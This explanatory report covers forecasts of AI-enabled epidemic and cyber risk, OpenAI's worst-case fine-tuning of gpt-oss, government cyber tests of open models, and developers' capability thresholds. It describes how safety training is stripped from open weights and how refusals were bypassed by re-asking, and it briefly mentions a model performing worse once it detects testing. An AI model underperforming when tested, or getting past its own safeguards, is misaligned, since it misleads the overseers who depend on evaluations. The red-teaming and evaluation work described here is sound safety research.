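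The institute then checked whether the more accurate forecasters held different views of the risk of an epidemic. It scored everyone on 12 questions about the trial of novices in a laboratory and picked out the top fifth, ten superforecasters and five biosecurity experts. Their median forecast for an outbreak in 2028 was 0.18%, compared with 0.3% for the whole panel, but with only 15 people that gap could easily be chance. They also disagreed with each other nearly as much as everyone else did, with the middle half of their forecasts running from 0.01% to 0.725%.

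Three months later, 65 of the 77 respondents answered again, having seen the trial results and each other's forecasts. Twenty-six lowered their estimate of the outbreak risk, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The change was small given how wrong they had been about the trial, but their estimates also covered risks that have little to do with how quickly novices learn. These include attacks by states or trained biologists and accidents at professional laboratories, which the institute counted as human-caused outbreaks.

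Respondents also estimated what the risk would be if someone repeated the trial in 2026 with newer models. If 25% of the AI group succeeded, and still only 5% of the internet group, their median estimate would be 0.7%. If half of the participants succeeded, it would be 1.3%. A tenfold rise in novices' success, from 5% to 50%, therefore corresponded to an estimated risk about four times as high. This implies that the forecasters thought novices' lack of skill mattered but was far from the only obstacle.

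Their estimates of the outbreak risk were much closer together in the second survey, which the institute describes as greater consensus. People who have just read one another's answers tend to converge whether or not they are becoming more accurate. For example, half of the respondents predicted that the AI group in a 2026 repeat of the trial would have a success rate between 6% and 7.5%. If that group had 77 people, as in the original trial, only exactly five successes would fall in that range, and the chance of that would be less than one in five even if the true rate were 7%.

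### Why other surveys give such different numbers

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports much larger percentages, from a three-round Delphi study of 272 AI experts in 37 countries between September and November 2025. On average, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 from AI used in weapons and cyberattacks at 21% if organisations and governments carried on as they were, and at 12% if they took "pragmatic and cost-effective" measures against AI risks.

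Lower estimates come from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022, in which the Forecasting Research Institute asked 89 superforecasters and 80 experts about dangers to humanity. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports that the superforecasters gave a 0.25% chance that an engineered pathogen would kill more than 1% of the world's population by 2030. The institute's regular panel on AI has since produced both very high and very low figures, published in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which is based on a survey in May and June 2026.

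| Survey | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, experts | Human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths | 2028 | Median 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI passes the virology test |
| Saeri and colleagues | Catastrophe from AI used in weapons or cyberattacks | To 2030 | Mean 21%, or 12% with measures |
| 2022 tournament, superforecasters | Engineered pathogen kills more than 1% of people | To 2030 | Median 0.25% |
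| 2026 AI panel, experts | AI-related catastrophe kills more than 10% of people | To 2030 | Median 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid progress |
| 2026 AI panel, experts | AI-driven event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage | To 2050 | Median 62% |

The forecasts vary mostly because they cover different events. In the Delphi study, a catastrophe meant more than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or civilization-scale damage to things such as democracy or privacy. The category covered autonomous weapons, cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so neither 12% nor 21% is an estimate of the chance of an AI-enabled epidemic. Nobody can work out from the published averages how much of either figure concerns biology.

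The financial threshold is also easier to reach than the number of deaths. Halstead and Righetti thought that a worst-case version of the 2017 worms could have cost about $100 billion without killing anyone. The Delphi experts judged harm over five years and were not limited to a single attack, so some may have added up the cost of ordinary cybercrime. Saeri and colleagues first set the threshold at $10 billion, then raised it because yearly damage from some of the risks already exceeded that.

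The 2026 panel gave very different probabilities for different events. Experts thought it more likely than not that AI would cause an event with 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. They most often expected the cause to be cyberattacks or errors that AI introduced into critical infrastructure, and less often people deliberately using AI as a weapon. For a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of humanity by 2050, their median forecast was 1% if AI progress is slow and 5% if it is rapid.

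The different forecast periods explain less of the gap between the estimates. If the risk is the same each year, 12% over five years is about 2.5% a year, and 21% is about 4.6%. A risk of 0.3% a year comes to about 1.5% over five years, only an eighth of the lower Delphi figure of 12%. The superforecasters' 2022 forecast of 0.25% works out at about 0.04% a year.

That last figure is surprisingly high next to the 0.3% for 2028. One per cent of the world's population is about 80 million people, 800 times the threshold of 100,000. If epidemics follow a power law with the exponent of 0.62 that Cirillo and Taleb estimated, one that passes 100,000 deaths has about a 1 in 63 chance of passing 80 million. A yearly risk of 0.3% for the smaller event then implies about 0.005% for the larger. The superforecasters' answer was eight times that. They may have thought deaths from engineered pathogens have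 an even heavier tail than deaths from natural ones, but people also find it hard to scale tiny probabilities consistently, and these answers came from two surveys years apart.

The choice of panel affects forecasts most for the most extreme outcomes. By the end of the 2022 tournament, biological risk experts gave a 1.01% chance that pathogens, natural or engineered, would reduce humanity to fewer than 5,000 people by 2100. The superforecasters gave 0.012%, about 80 times lower. Only seven biological risk experts answered the final survey. The original 14 had included eight graduate students, and the institute had recruited partly through organisations concerned with human extinction. *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, by Bridget Williams and the institute, warns against treating these experts as representative of the field.

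The two groups gave fairly similar answers about specific routes to disaster, such as laboratory leaks and the use of biological weapons. Williams and the institute suggest that one or both groups failed to connect their estimates for these routes with their estimates of the overall risk, or that the experts were thinking of routes the survey left out, such as an AI releasing a pathogen on its own.

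Forecasters disagreed partly about which historical record to use. For natural pathogens, most teams started from a 0.3–0.35% yearly chance of an epidemic that kills more than 1% of people within five years. That rate implies a chance of roughly 20–24% by 2100, but the superforecasters' median was 3.62%, apparently because they expected medicine and disease surveillance to keep improving. For most kinds of biological attack, the record contained no cases, so forecasters had to argue from motives and technology. Many doubted that a state would want a weapon it could not aim, while others replied that this would not deter a group that wanted to kill everyone.

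The Delphi panel was larger, but its members were specialists in AI risk who were not required to have a record of accurate forecasts. Some had put themselves forward, and they rated only the risks they claimed to know about. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be unusually worried and that domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than superforecasters do.

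The question format probably pushed their answers up as well. Each expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of severity, from negligible to catastrophic. Someone with no opinion who spread the points evenly would give catastrophe 20%, and someone who put a few points in every level to be safe would give it 5%. On average, the experts gave each of the 24 risks in the study at least a 5% chance of catastrophe, even with measures in place. Because the format invites whole percentage points, it is poorly suited to distinguishing a 1% risk from a 0.01% risk.

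These figures are also means, whereas the institute reports medians. If nine experts out of ten had given 5% and the tenth 75%, the mean would be 12% and the median 5%. Saeri and colleagues also deliberately left the "pragmatic" measures undefined, so each expert imagined a different set of policies. This makes the drop from 21% to 12% harder to interpret than the biologists' answers about two named safeguards.

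Saeri and colleagues argue that many risk management systems would treat a 10% chance of catastrophe within five years as intolerable and would probably make action mandatory. In a footnote, they describe their percentages as summaries of expert belief rather than "calibrated real-world frequencies". A regulator applying a fixed limit to these percentages would need them to be calibrated.

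## Testing the most dangerous version of an open model

In one of its forecasts, the biosecurity panel assumed that AI companies would keep their most advanced models closed. Developers of open-weight models instead publish the models' parameters, or weights, so anyone can download, run and modify them. OpenAI published two such models, called gpt-oss, in August 2025. Before releasing them, its researchers trained copies of the larger one to be as capable as possible in biology and cybersecurity, because an attacker might do the same. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) reported in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* that the altered copies were generally less capable than OpenAI's closed model o3 and added little to what other open models could already do.

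Here, "worst case" means the greatest capability that anyone could give a harmful version of the model, whatever damage follows. The worm and pandemic scenarios described worst-case damage, which can differ greatly from worst-case capability, since even a very capable model causes no deaths if nobody misuses it. Wallace and colleagues did not estimate how many attacks would follow or how much damage each would do, so their study gives no figure for deaths or financial losses. The 2026 conference version of *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* still concludes that the "net new harm" from the release is limited, which is a judgement based on test scores rather than a measurement of harm.

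### How OpenAI tested gpt-oss

Developers of open models usually reported how often the published version refused harmful requests. This refusal rate shows little about what an attacker could do with the weights. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, attackers can undo a model's safety training, remove the code meant to block harmful uses, or train the model further for a harmful purpose.

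OpenAI imagined an attacker with technical expertise, good computing infrastructure, relevant training material and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a similar model from scratch. Its researchers first trained gpt-oss to comply with requests it would normally refuse. Refusals fell to almost zero, and the model kept its general abilities. The researchers then trained one copy further in biology, with access to a web browser, and another on hacking exercises. OpenAI did not release either copy.

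OpenAI compared the altered copies with its own model o3 and with three Chinese open models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking. It had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level at which a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If an altered copy was no more capable than o3, it should be below High too.

### Results in biology

In the model card, the technical document published with gpt-oss, OpenAI compared the models with human experts on five biology tests.

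| Test | Expert score | Altered gpt-oss and o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Long written questions about biological threats | about 20% | Above |
| Solving problems in virology experiments | 40% (average) | Above |
| Practical knowledge that is hard to find in print | 63% (80th percentile) | Above |
| Finding errors in published laboratory protocols | 42% (median) | Below |
| Finding errors in unpublished laboratory protocols | 36.4% (80th percentile) | Below |

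Wallace and colleagues found that the altered copy scored one point higher than o3 on the practical knowledge test and lower on the others. The model card ranks o3 first on every test except the written questions, for which the card gives no ranking. The two results may differ because Wallace and colleagues tested a nearly finished version of gpt-oss, but one point is too little to matter. SecureBio ran four more tests, and the altered copy's average score was about the same as o3's.

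The altered copy was therefore close to o3, and the conclusion that it was below High depends heavily on OpenAI's judgement of o3. A model below High can still add to the risk. On a written test, o3 had already matched a top team of virologists, a result that the biosecurity panel had associated with a much higher risk of an epidemic.

On most of the biology tests, at least one other open model scored at or near the level of gpt-oss. The main exception was the test on unpublished protocols, where gpt-oss did significantly better than its open competitors even before the extra training. But OpenAI did not give the competitors any extra training, which would probably have raised their scores, so the comparison may overstate how much gpt-oss added.

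### Results in cybersecurity

Extra training made little difference to the model's hacking ability. On professional-level puzzles, the altered copy scored three percentage points below o3, and its improvement over the original was within the margin of error. OpenAI also tested the models in five simulated computer networks, where no model completed an attack without help.

In biology, most of the improvement came from removing refusals and adding the browser. But the original gpt-oss never refused the hacking tasks, and browsing rarely helped with them. The model failed at these tasks mostly because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up too soon. OpenAI had already trained it extensively in the general skills needed to avoid these mistakes, so more hacking practice did little to correct them.

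Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 attempts at each professional puzzle to solve 75% of them. An attacker searching public code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to enter a live network probably could not do so unnoticed. The model may therefore be more useful for the first kind of attack.

### METR's review

OpenAI asked METR, SecureBio and the researcher Daniel Kang to review its method. METR (2025) received an early draft of the study, a description of the training material and records of tests on an altered copy of o4-mini, another OpenAI model. This let METR comment on the method before OpenAI applied it to gpt-oss. OpenAI limited the review to suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR did not assess whether the company should publish the weights.

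METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent. Several concerned the test on published protocols, because o3 had beaten the experts on the other three biology tests OpenAI was using. An earlier version of the protocol test had overstated the models' performance, so OpenAI corrected it and tested all the models again. OpenAI also gave the biology copy more relevant training, described the imagined attacker's resources more clearly, and reported how much of the improvement came from removing refusals.

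OpenAI acted on 11 of the three reviewers' 22 recommendations. It declined, for example, to give the models repeated attempts at every task and keep the best result, because it had done this on some tests and expected little further gain.

METR judged that OpenAI had carried out five of the six urgent recommendations and part of the sixth, which was to publish clear criteria for High capability. OpenAI first replied that it considered all the evidence together. It later said it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them or the reasons for them. Outsiders therefore cannot check how far below High the altered copy was, or whether slightly higher scores would have changed the decision.

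METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its account before publication. METR said it removed a comparison with the unpublished draft at OpenAI's request but did not change its conclusions.

### When a failed attempt is evidence of a ceiling

Researchers looking for the most dangerous version of an open model can test only the versions they manage to build. The most dangerous one they build is a lower bound on how dangerous the model can be made. Their failure to build a more dangerous version is not good evidence that nobody can, unless they tried about as hard as a serious attacker would.

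Suppose there is a 30% chance that a model could reach High with the right training, and that a thorough team would find that training 70% of the time when it exists. If the team doesn't find it, the chance falls to about 11%. If the search was instead done by a hurried team that would find it only 20% of the time, the chance is still about 26% after the team fails.

OpenAI's team had one large advantage over most attackers, the training system used for the company's leading models. But Wallace and colleagues acknowledged that their training material was limited, their tools were simple, and their hacking exercises included no previously unknown flaws in real software. OpenAI said that the biology tests were designed to measure "upper-bound capabilities", but that the cybersecurity results were probably lower bounds. Neither set of results is a strict upper bound, because OpenAI could not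 rule out a better method.

The team also did not restore the biological material that OpenAI had filtered out before the original training. The omission may not have mattered much, since gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, which OpenAI had trained without the same filtering. Other evidence suggests filtering can have a large effect. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an experiment in which filtering out text about biological hazards made a model more than ten times as resistant to relearning the subject as methods applied after the original training did.

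A group with more money than OpenAI's imagined attacker could improve the model further, and it need not have harmful aims. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains the model extensively for its own work and then publishes the new weights. An attacker could start from that version without paying for the improvement. OpenAI's study did not cover this possibility.

Attackers can also use methods that did not exist when the developer ran its tests. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) points out that training on a few examples and longer reasoning can already raise a model's performance well above what its developer advertised. The developer of a closed model can respond by adding safeguards or withdrawing the model, but publishing an open model is irreversible, as *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*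 (2026) emphasises. The developer of an open model therefore has to estimate what attackers will be able to do with the weights for as long as the model remains useful to them. That period may be short if better open models soon appear, but those models pose the same problem at a higher level of ability.

### The rising baseline

OpenAI gave more weight to marginal risk than it had for earlier releases, because it could do little to stop misuse once the weights were public. Critics object that comparing each release with existing models lets the accepted level of danger rise gradually. Suppose tests cannot reliably distinguish models whose scores are less than five points apart, and each new open model scores four points higher than the last. Every developer can say that its model makes no clear difference, but after five releases the best score has risen by 20 points.

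The baseline for comparison changed while OpenAI was testing gpt-oss. The company at first compared it mainly with DeepSeek R1-0528, and the altered copy scored about three to five points higher in SecureBio's tests. Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2 then came out, and OpenAI concluded that gpt-oss did not significantly advance the abilities of open models in biology. These newer models made gpt-oss look like a smaller addition, but it was no less dangerous than before.

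Supporters of the comparison can reply that if an attacker can already download an equally capable model, keeping a new one closed prevents little harm and denies the public its benefits. More than 70 companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, urged policymakers in July 2026 not to prohibit open weights, according to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*. They argued that defenders need models comparable to those of attackers. Hugging Face, which hosts open models, had used some to investigate a break-in by OpenAI's AI agents after closed models misclassified the investigation as an attack and refused to help.

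This argument works well for a single release but less well as a rule for the whole industry, because each new model becomes part of the baseline for the next. A developer could avoid this problem by also setting a fixed limit and keeping closed any model that someone could push past it. Wallace and colleagues recommended considering absolute as well as marginal risk for this reason, and warned that a series of small advances could take open models to High or beyond. OpenAI considered both for gpt-oss, but it did not publish its thresholds for High, so outsiders cannot tell whether the limit stays fixed. Even a public limit would not stop other developers from releasing more capable models.

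### How far open models have moved

In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a comparison of open and closed models. The strongest open model in the comparison was GLM-5.2, released in June 2026. On 70 short hacking tasks, it performed about as well as the best closed models released four months earlier. In longer simulated attacks, it matched a closed model released nearly seven months earlier. For open models released between January and September 2025, AISI had measured a gap of six to ten months.

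Cost could also affect the number of attacks. AISI calculated that a long simulated attack would cost about $85 with either of two closed Anthropic models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with another open model, DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek V4-Pro was less capable, but an attacker could make about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with either closed model.

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3, a model from the Beijing company Moonshot AI. CAISI (2026) published the results on 23 July, and TechInformed reports that Moonshot later released the model's weights. The exploit-writing test below used flaws in the software behind the Chrome browser, and its scores come from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

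| Result | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Leading US closed models (average) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score on the exploit-writing test | 24.4% | 32.2% | 76.2% |
| Flaws exploited to run any code the attacker chose, out of 41 | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| Average step reached in a 32-step network attack | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |

In one of ten attempts, Kimi K3 completed the whole network attack, which AISI estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In OpenAI's tests a year earlier, neither gpt-oss nor o3 had completed even the simpler simulated attacks without help. The networks were different, so the results don't measure the rate of progress exactly, but they suggest that OpenAI's finding about gpt-oss soon became a poor guide to other open models. CAISI concluded that Kimi K3 can attack small, weakly defended business networks on its own if someone directs it to and gives it initial access. The simulated network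 had no active defenders and was built with a route for the attack.

These assessments are not worst-case tests like OpenAI's. AISI made no special effort to improve the open models' performance, and said its results probably slightly understate what the models can do. DeepSeek V4-Pro refused some tasks, but AISI got around the refusals by asking again. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting exploits or attacks.

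Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, later found a similar gap using a combined index of cyber ability. By then, the leading open model was GLM-5.3, according to Barry in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*.

The closed models have also improved quickly. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes a later AISI test in which GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra took control of a much better protected simulated network in every completed run. The older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. OpenAI's safeguards were off, nobody was defending the network, and a configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended. If open models continue to trail by four to seven months, one might reach this level in 2027. But AISI cautions that the gap it measured does not predict whether open models will reproduce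 the largest recent advances.

The official comparisons cover only cybersecurity, and a gap of a few months there may not apply to biology. In RAND's *Biosecurity in the Age of AI* (2026), the molecular biologist Steph Guerra said her team found several open models "quite comparable" to the leading models in biology and removed their safeguards easily and cheaply. She added that getting information from a model is only a small step towards an attack, and that testing the risk from start to finish is very hard.

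### Whether other developers run such tests

Few developers appear to have followed OpenAI's example. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, published a year after gpt-oss was released, states that its authors knew of no other leading open model whose developer had reported training harmful copies before release. Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches*, reviewed 37 families of open models released between January 2025 and April 2026. Only one family met all four of their proposed evaluation standards, and most met none. Developers may have run tests without publishing them, but outsiders cannot rely on unpublished results.

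OpenAI did not repeat the full exercise for gpt-oss-safeguard, a later pair of open models that classify content according to a written policy. It had made them from the original gpt-oss models without adding biological or cybersecurity data, and decided that the earlier worst-case results still applied. That is reasonable for a small change to the same model, but it would not justify applying the 2025 results to a new, more capable one.

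The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) recommends treating worst-case tests with harmful training as a necessary step before any open release. It also recommends testing other ways of altering a model, such as editing its weights directly or merging it with another model. OpenAI's study, the most thorough published test of this kind, concentrated on further training and so covered only some of the methods an attacker could use.

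## Capability thresholds set by AI developers

OpenAI judged its altered gpt-oss models against "High", one of the capability thresholds it uses to decide when a model needs stronger safeguards. Anthropic and Google DeepMind have their own thresholds. All three companies define thresholds by what a model can do or how much it would help an attacker, but none states how probable a disaster must be before a model crosses one. Outside researchers have tried to calculate such a figure and have produced one for cyberattacks, using many inputs they chose themselves, but not for biological attacks.

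### The current thresholds

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) defines two capability levels, High and Critical, for each area of danger. In biology and chemistry, a High model could meaningfully help novices create known threats. A Critical model could enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or carry out the whole process itself if connected to laboratory equipment.

OpenAI rates a model High in cybersecurity if it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets, or automate the discovery and exploitation of software flaws useful to attackers. It rates a model Critical if the model can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. OpenAI requires safeguards before it releases a High model. For a Critical model, it also requires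 safeguards during development, and it promised to halt further development until it had specified those safeguards.

Anthropic has two levels for chemical and biological weapons, which Anterola and colleagues quote from its April 2026 policy documents. A model reaches the lower level, CB-1, if it significantly helps people with basic technical backgrounds make and use weapons that could cause catastrophic damage. It reaches CB-2 if it significantly helps more capable attackers, such as teams with expert support, cause catastrophes far worse than COVID-19. Anthropic has no cyber threshold. It put off setting one in an earlier version of its policy, then dropped the category in February 2026.

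Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has one critical level for cyberattacks and one for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches either level if it helps attackers enough to add expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. In April 2026 the company added a lower level for weapons that could cause significant but not severe harm.

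That April version appears to be Google DeepMind's latest. OpenAI's published framework still dates from April 2025, but the company said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

### The harm behind the thresholds

OpenAI counts harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. An epidemic that killed 10,000 people, the minimum in Righetti's model, would meet this threshold, but the worst-case computer worm that Halstead and Righetti estimated, at about $100 billion, would not. OpenAI also works on smaller harms, and it says it set this threshold high so that the most severe risks get enough attention. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document for its legal duties in California and Europe, uses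 California's definition of a catastrophe, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured.

Anthropic gives no number of deaths in the wording of its two levels, only the comparison with COVID-19. Google DeepMind doesn't define "severe" with a number either. Two experts could therefore agree on how much a model helps attackers but disagree about whether it has reached Google DeepMind's critical level, because one thinks "severe" means a thousand deaths and the other a million.

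OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021, so a new model can be rated High in biology even if it only matches last year's open models. This partly avoids the problem of the rising baseline, but the problem returns when a company decides whether to release a model. Google DeepMind considers what other public models can do when it makes that decision, and reasons that a release adds little risk if equally capable models with weak safeguards are already available.

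*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a forum commentary, makes a different criticism of the cyber levels, which is that a dangerous model might not count as High because AI could greatly increase what human hackers can do before it automates their work. The commentary also calls the Critical level extremely high, but less than 17 months after publishing that level, OpenAI had a model that it judged to meet it.

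### Decisions in 2025 and 2026

| Date | Model | Developer's decision |
|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Claude Opus 4 | CB-1, as a precaution |
| July 2025 | ChatGPT Agent | High in biology |
| August 2025 | GPT-5 | Treated as High in biology, as a precaution |
| November 2025 | Gemini 3 Pro | Below the critical level for weapons |
| April 2026 | Claude Mythos Preview | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5 | High in biology and cybersecurity |
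| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | Critical in cybersecurity |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5.5 | CB-1 but not CB-2 |
| November 2026 | GPT-6 Cyber | Critical in cybersecurity |

Astra was the first model that OpenAI placed at the Critical level. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* bases this decision on the model's ability, given suitable tools and access, to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without step-by-step human direction. OpenAI also announced stronger safeguards for the release.

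OpenAI released a more specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, to a small group of vetted customers on 5 November. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports OpenAI's claim that the model helped develop working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and that 588 of the flaws were previously unknown. These figures measure the model's ability, not damage. OpenAI's researchers also used the model to find 81 serious flaws in the Firefox browser, and Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has begun to release fixes.

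Anthropic's CB-2 decisions depend heavily on how it interprets the threshold's wording. When it assessed Claude Opus 4.7 in April 2026, it wrote that the wording, read literally, already described many models. It decided that Opus 4.7 did not reach CB-2 because it thought a literal reading missed the risk the policy was meant to address, and it said it would probably revise the wording. Anthropic no longer specifies in advance which tests would show that a model has crossed either level, so outsiders can't predict its decisions from test results.

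Anthropic had no cyber threshold for Mythos Preview to cross, although the model did better on a simulated attack than GPT-5.5, which OpenAI rated High. Anterola and colleagues treat the missing threshold as a gap in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic still restricted Mythos to a limited group of vetted organisations, but without a threshold, outsiders have no written commitment to hold a company to.

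Google DeepMind also sets "alert thresholds" slightly below its critical levels as an early warning. Gemini 3.1 Pro reached the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level, according to a summary by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in companies' published documents. To judge cyber risk, Google DeepMind studied past attacks and asked experts what each step had cost and how far AI could reduce that cost. If one step makes up 80% of the cost of an attack and AI makes that step ten times cheaper, the whole attack becomes about 3.6 times cheaper. Calculating the expected harm would still require estimating how many more people would then attack.

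### What "cannot rule out" means

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that Astra had critical cyber capabilities. It had reached this conclusion the night before, based on internal tests from the previous few days and the opinions of experts. On 1 September, with more evidence, it said it believed that Astra met the threshold.

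A company that says it cannot rule out a dangerous capability will apply stronger safeguards unless the evidence shows that the model doesn't need them. OpenAI did this with GPT-5, which it treated as having High capability in biology without definitive evidence that it did. In December 2025 it extended the approach to future models and began planning as though each one could reach High capability in cybersecurity. By then, its models' scores on a hacking exercise had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

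When a company says it "cannot rule out" that a model has crossed a threshold, readers can't tell how likely the company thinks a crossing is. A company that wants to be 95% sure a model is below the threshold could say this whether it puts the chance of a crossing at 6% or 60%. The phrase may also become more common simply because tests become too easy. Once every new model gets nearly full marks on written questions about biological weapons, a high score no longer distinguishes a model above the threshold from one just below it.

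Precaution makes sense when safeguards are a small burden compared with the possible harm. But a list of models that companies have treated as High is poor evidence of how many models have reached that threshold, and it can't replace a measurement in a risk model.

### Turning uplift into expected deaths

Anthropic has measured biological uplift in trials that compare people's results with and without a model. Anterola and colleagues report that scores for laboratory protocols were 1.82 times as high with Claude Opus 4 and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5, just below a threshold of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance. Opus 4.6 was slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5 and made more critical errors. The trials were small and Anthropic reported no confidence intervals, so these differences could all be due to chance. A model may also perform worse than it could if it detects that it is being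 tested.

The two-fold threshold does not obviously correspond to a level of risk, because a score is not a probability of success. Suppose, however, that a doubled score did mean a doubled chance of laboratory success. In Righetti's model of lone attackers, if AI doubles that chance for everyone without a PhD, the yearly chance of an epidemic rises from 0.16% to 0.19% under his central estimates. At 2.5 million deaths per epidemic, that is about 900 additional expected deaths a year. If AI also doubles the success rate of biologists with PhDs, the yearly chance rises to 0.31% and the additional expected deaths to about 3,900.

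A developer could set a threshold by running the same calculation backwards. If it accepted no more than 1,000 additional expected deaths a year, the highest acceptable multiple would be about 2.1 if AI helped only people without PhDs, but about 1.25 if it helped biologists with PhDs just as much. If people were 30 times less willing to attack than Righetti assumed, as one of his own comparisons may imply, the limit of 2.1 would rise to 34. An uplift threshold derived from harm therefore depends at least as much on who the attackers are as on what the trial measures.

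### A 32-step test as a common threshold

Anterola and colleagues propose that all developers adopt the same minimum threshold for cyberattack capability, one that outsiders could check. They base the threshold on AISI's 32-step attack on a simulated company network.

| Model | Release | Average steps completed | Runs with all 32 steps completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | August 2024 | 1.7 | 0 of 10 |
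| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 11 | 0 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 16 | 0 of 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 22 | 2 of 10 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | 22 | 6 of 10 |

They preferred this test to Cybench, one of the two benchmarks in SaferAI's risk models, because Cybench consists of separate puzzles rather than a whole attack, and the best models now solve about 93% of them. They propose that a developer must strengthen its safeguards once a model completes all 32 steps. No model released before 2026 had done so, and they argue that companies would find it harder to dispute whether a model has ever completed the test than whether a chosen success rate, such as 5%, is the right threshold. They also want higher thresholds for finding unknown flaws and for attacking well-defended targets.

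Models do better when they can use more computing. Raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. Anterola and colleagues therefore set the limit at 100 million. GPT-4o's limit was 10 million, so its score is not directly comparable.

To stop a single lucky run from deciding the result, they also require the lower end of a confidence interval for the completion rate to be above zero. This doesn't work, because with the type of interval they chose, the lower end is above zero whenever a model succeeds at least once. Doing more runs therefore makes a model more likely to trigger the safeguards. A model that completes the attack 5% of the time has a 40% chance of triggering them in ten runs and a 92% chance in fifty.

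### The estimate of 67.9 billion dollars

To show how much harm such a threshold might represent, Anterola and colleagues estimated how much a model as capable as Mythos Preview would add to the cost of cybercrime if anyone could use it. They started from a worldwide cost of $500 billion a year without AI, taken from a 2026 study by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, who reviewed 27 earlier estimates and combined a British survey of businesses, an American survey of individuals and data on cybersecurity spending. The total includes the cost of defence but not stolen trade secrets or damaged reputations. Victims reported losses of $16.6 billion to the FBI in 2024, which Anterola and colleagues treat as a lower bound because many victims never report their losses.

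The estimate divides the $500 billion among ten types of attack. For each type, it assumes a number of attempts added by AI, a success rate for those attempts and a cost per success. For example, it assumes 80 million attempts a year to steal passwords and take over accounts. It then assumes that AI adds 20%, or 16 million, and that 12% of these added attempts succeed at a cost of $10,000 each.

| Type of attack | Extra attempts a year | Share that succeed | Cost per success | Added harm a year |
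|---|---|---|---|---|
| Password theft and account takeover | 16 million | 12% | $10,000 | $19.2 billion |
| Basic malware | 3 million | 12% | $20,000 | $7.2 billion |
| Email fraud against businesses | 300,000 | 20% | $250,000 | $15 billion |
| Ransomware against small firms | 50,000 | 30% | $550,000 | $8.25 billion |
| Ransomware against large firms | 5,000 | 60% | $4 million | $12 billion |
| Data theft from large firms | 2,500 | 60% | $4 million | $6 billion |
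| Four rarer types, including sabotage | about 160 | 1% or less | $50 million to $10 billion | about $0.25 billion |

The total is $67.9 billion a year. The calculation uses the 32-step test only to set the success rate against large firms at 60%, because Mythos Preview completed the test in six of ten runs.

Anterola and colleagues then multiplied the result by a factor that depends on how the model is released. Open weights double the estimated harm, because attackers can copy the model and remove its safeguards. Vetting customers reduces it sharply, but less for skilled attackers. They assumed that amateur criminals would keep 0.1% of the exposure they have with public access, while state hackers would keep 9% because they can pose as legitimate customers.

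| Release | Harm compared with public access | Added harm a year |
|---|---|---|
| Open weights | 200% | $135.8 billion |
| Public access | 100% | $67.9 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | 45–60% | $39.3 billion |
| Vetted customers only | 0.1–9% | $0.32 billion |
| Use inside the company only | close to zero | less than $0.01 billion |

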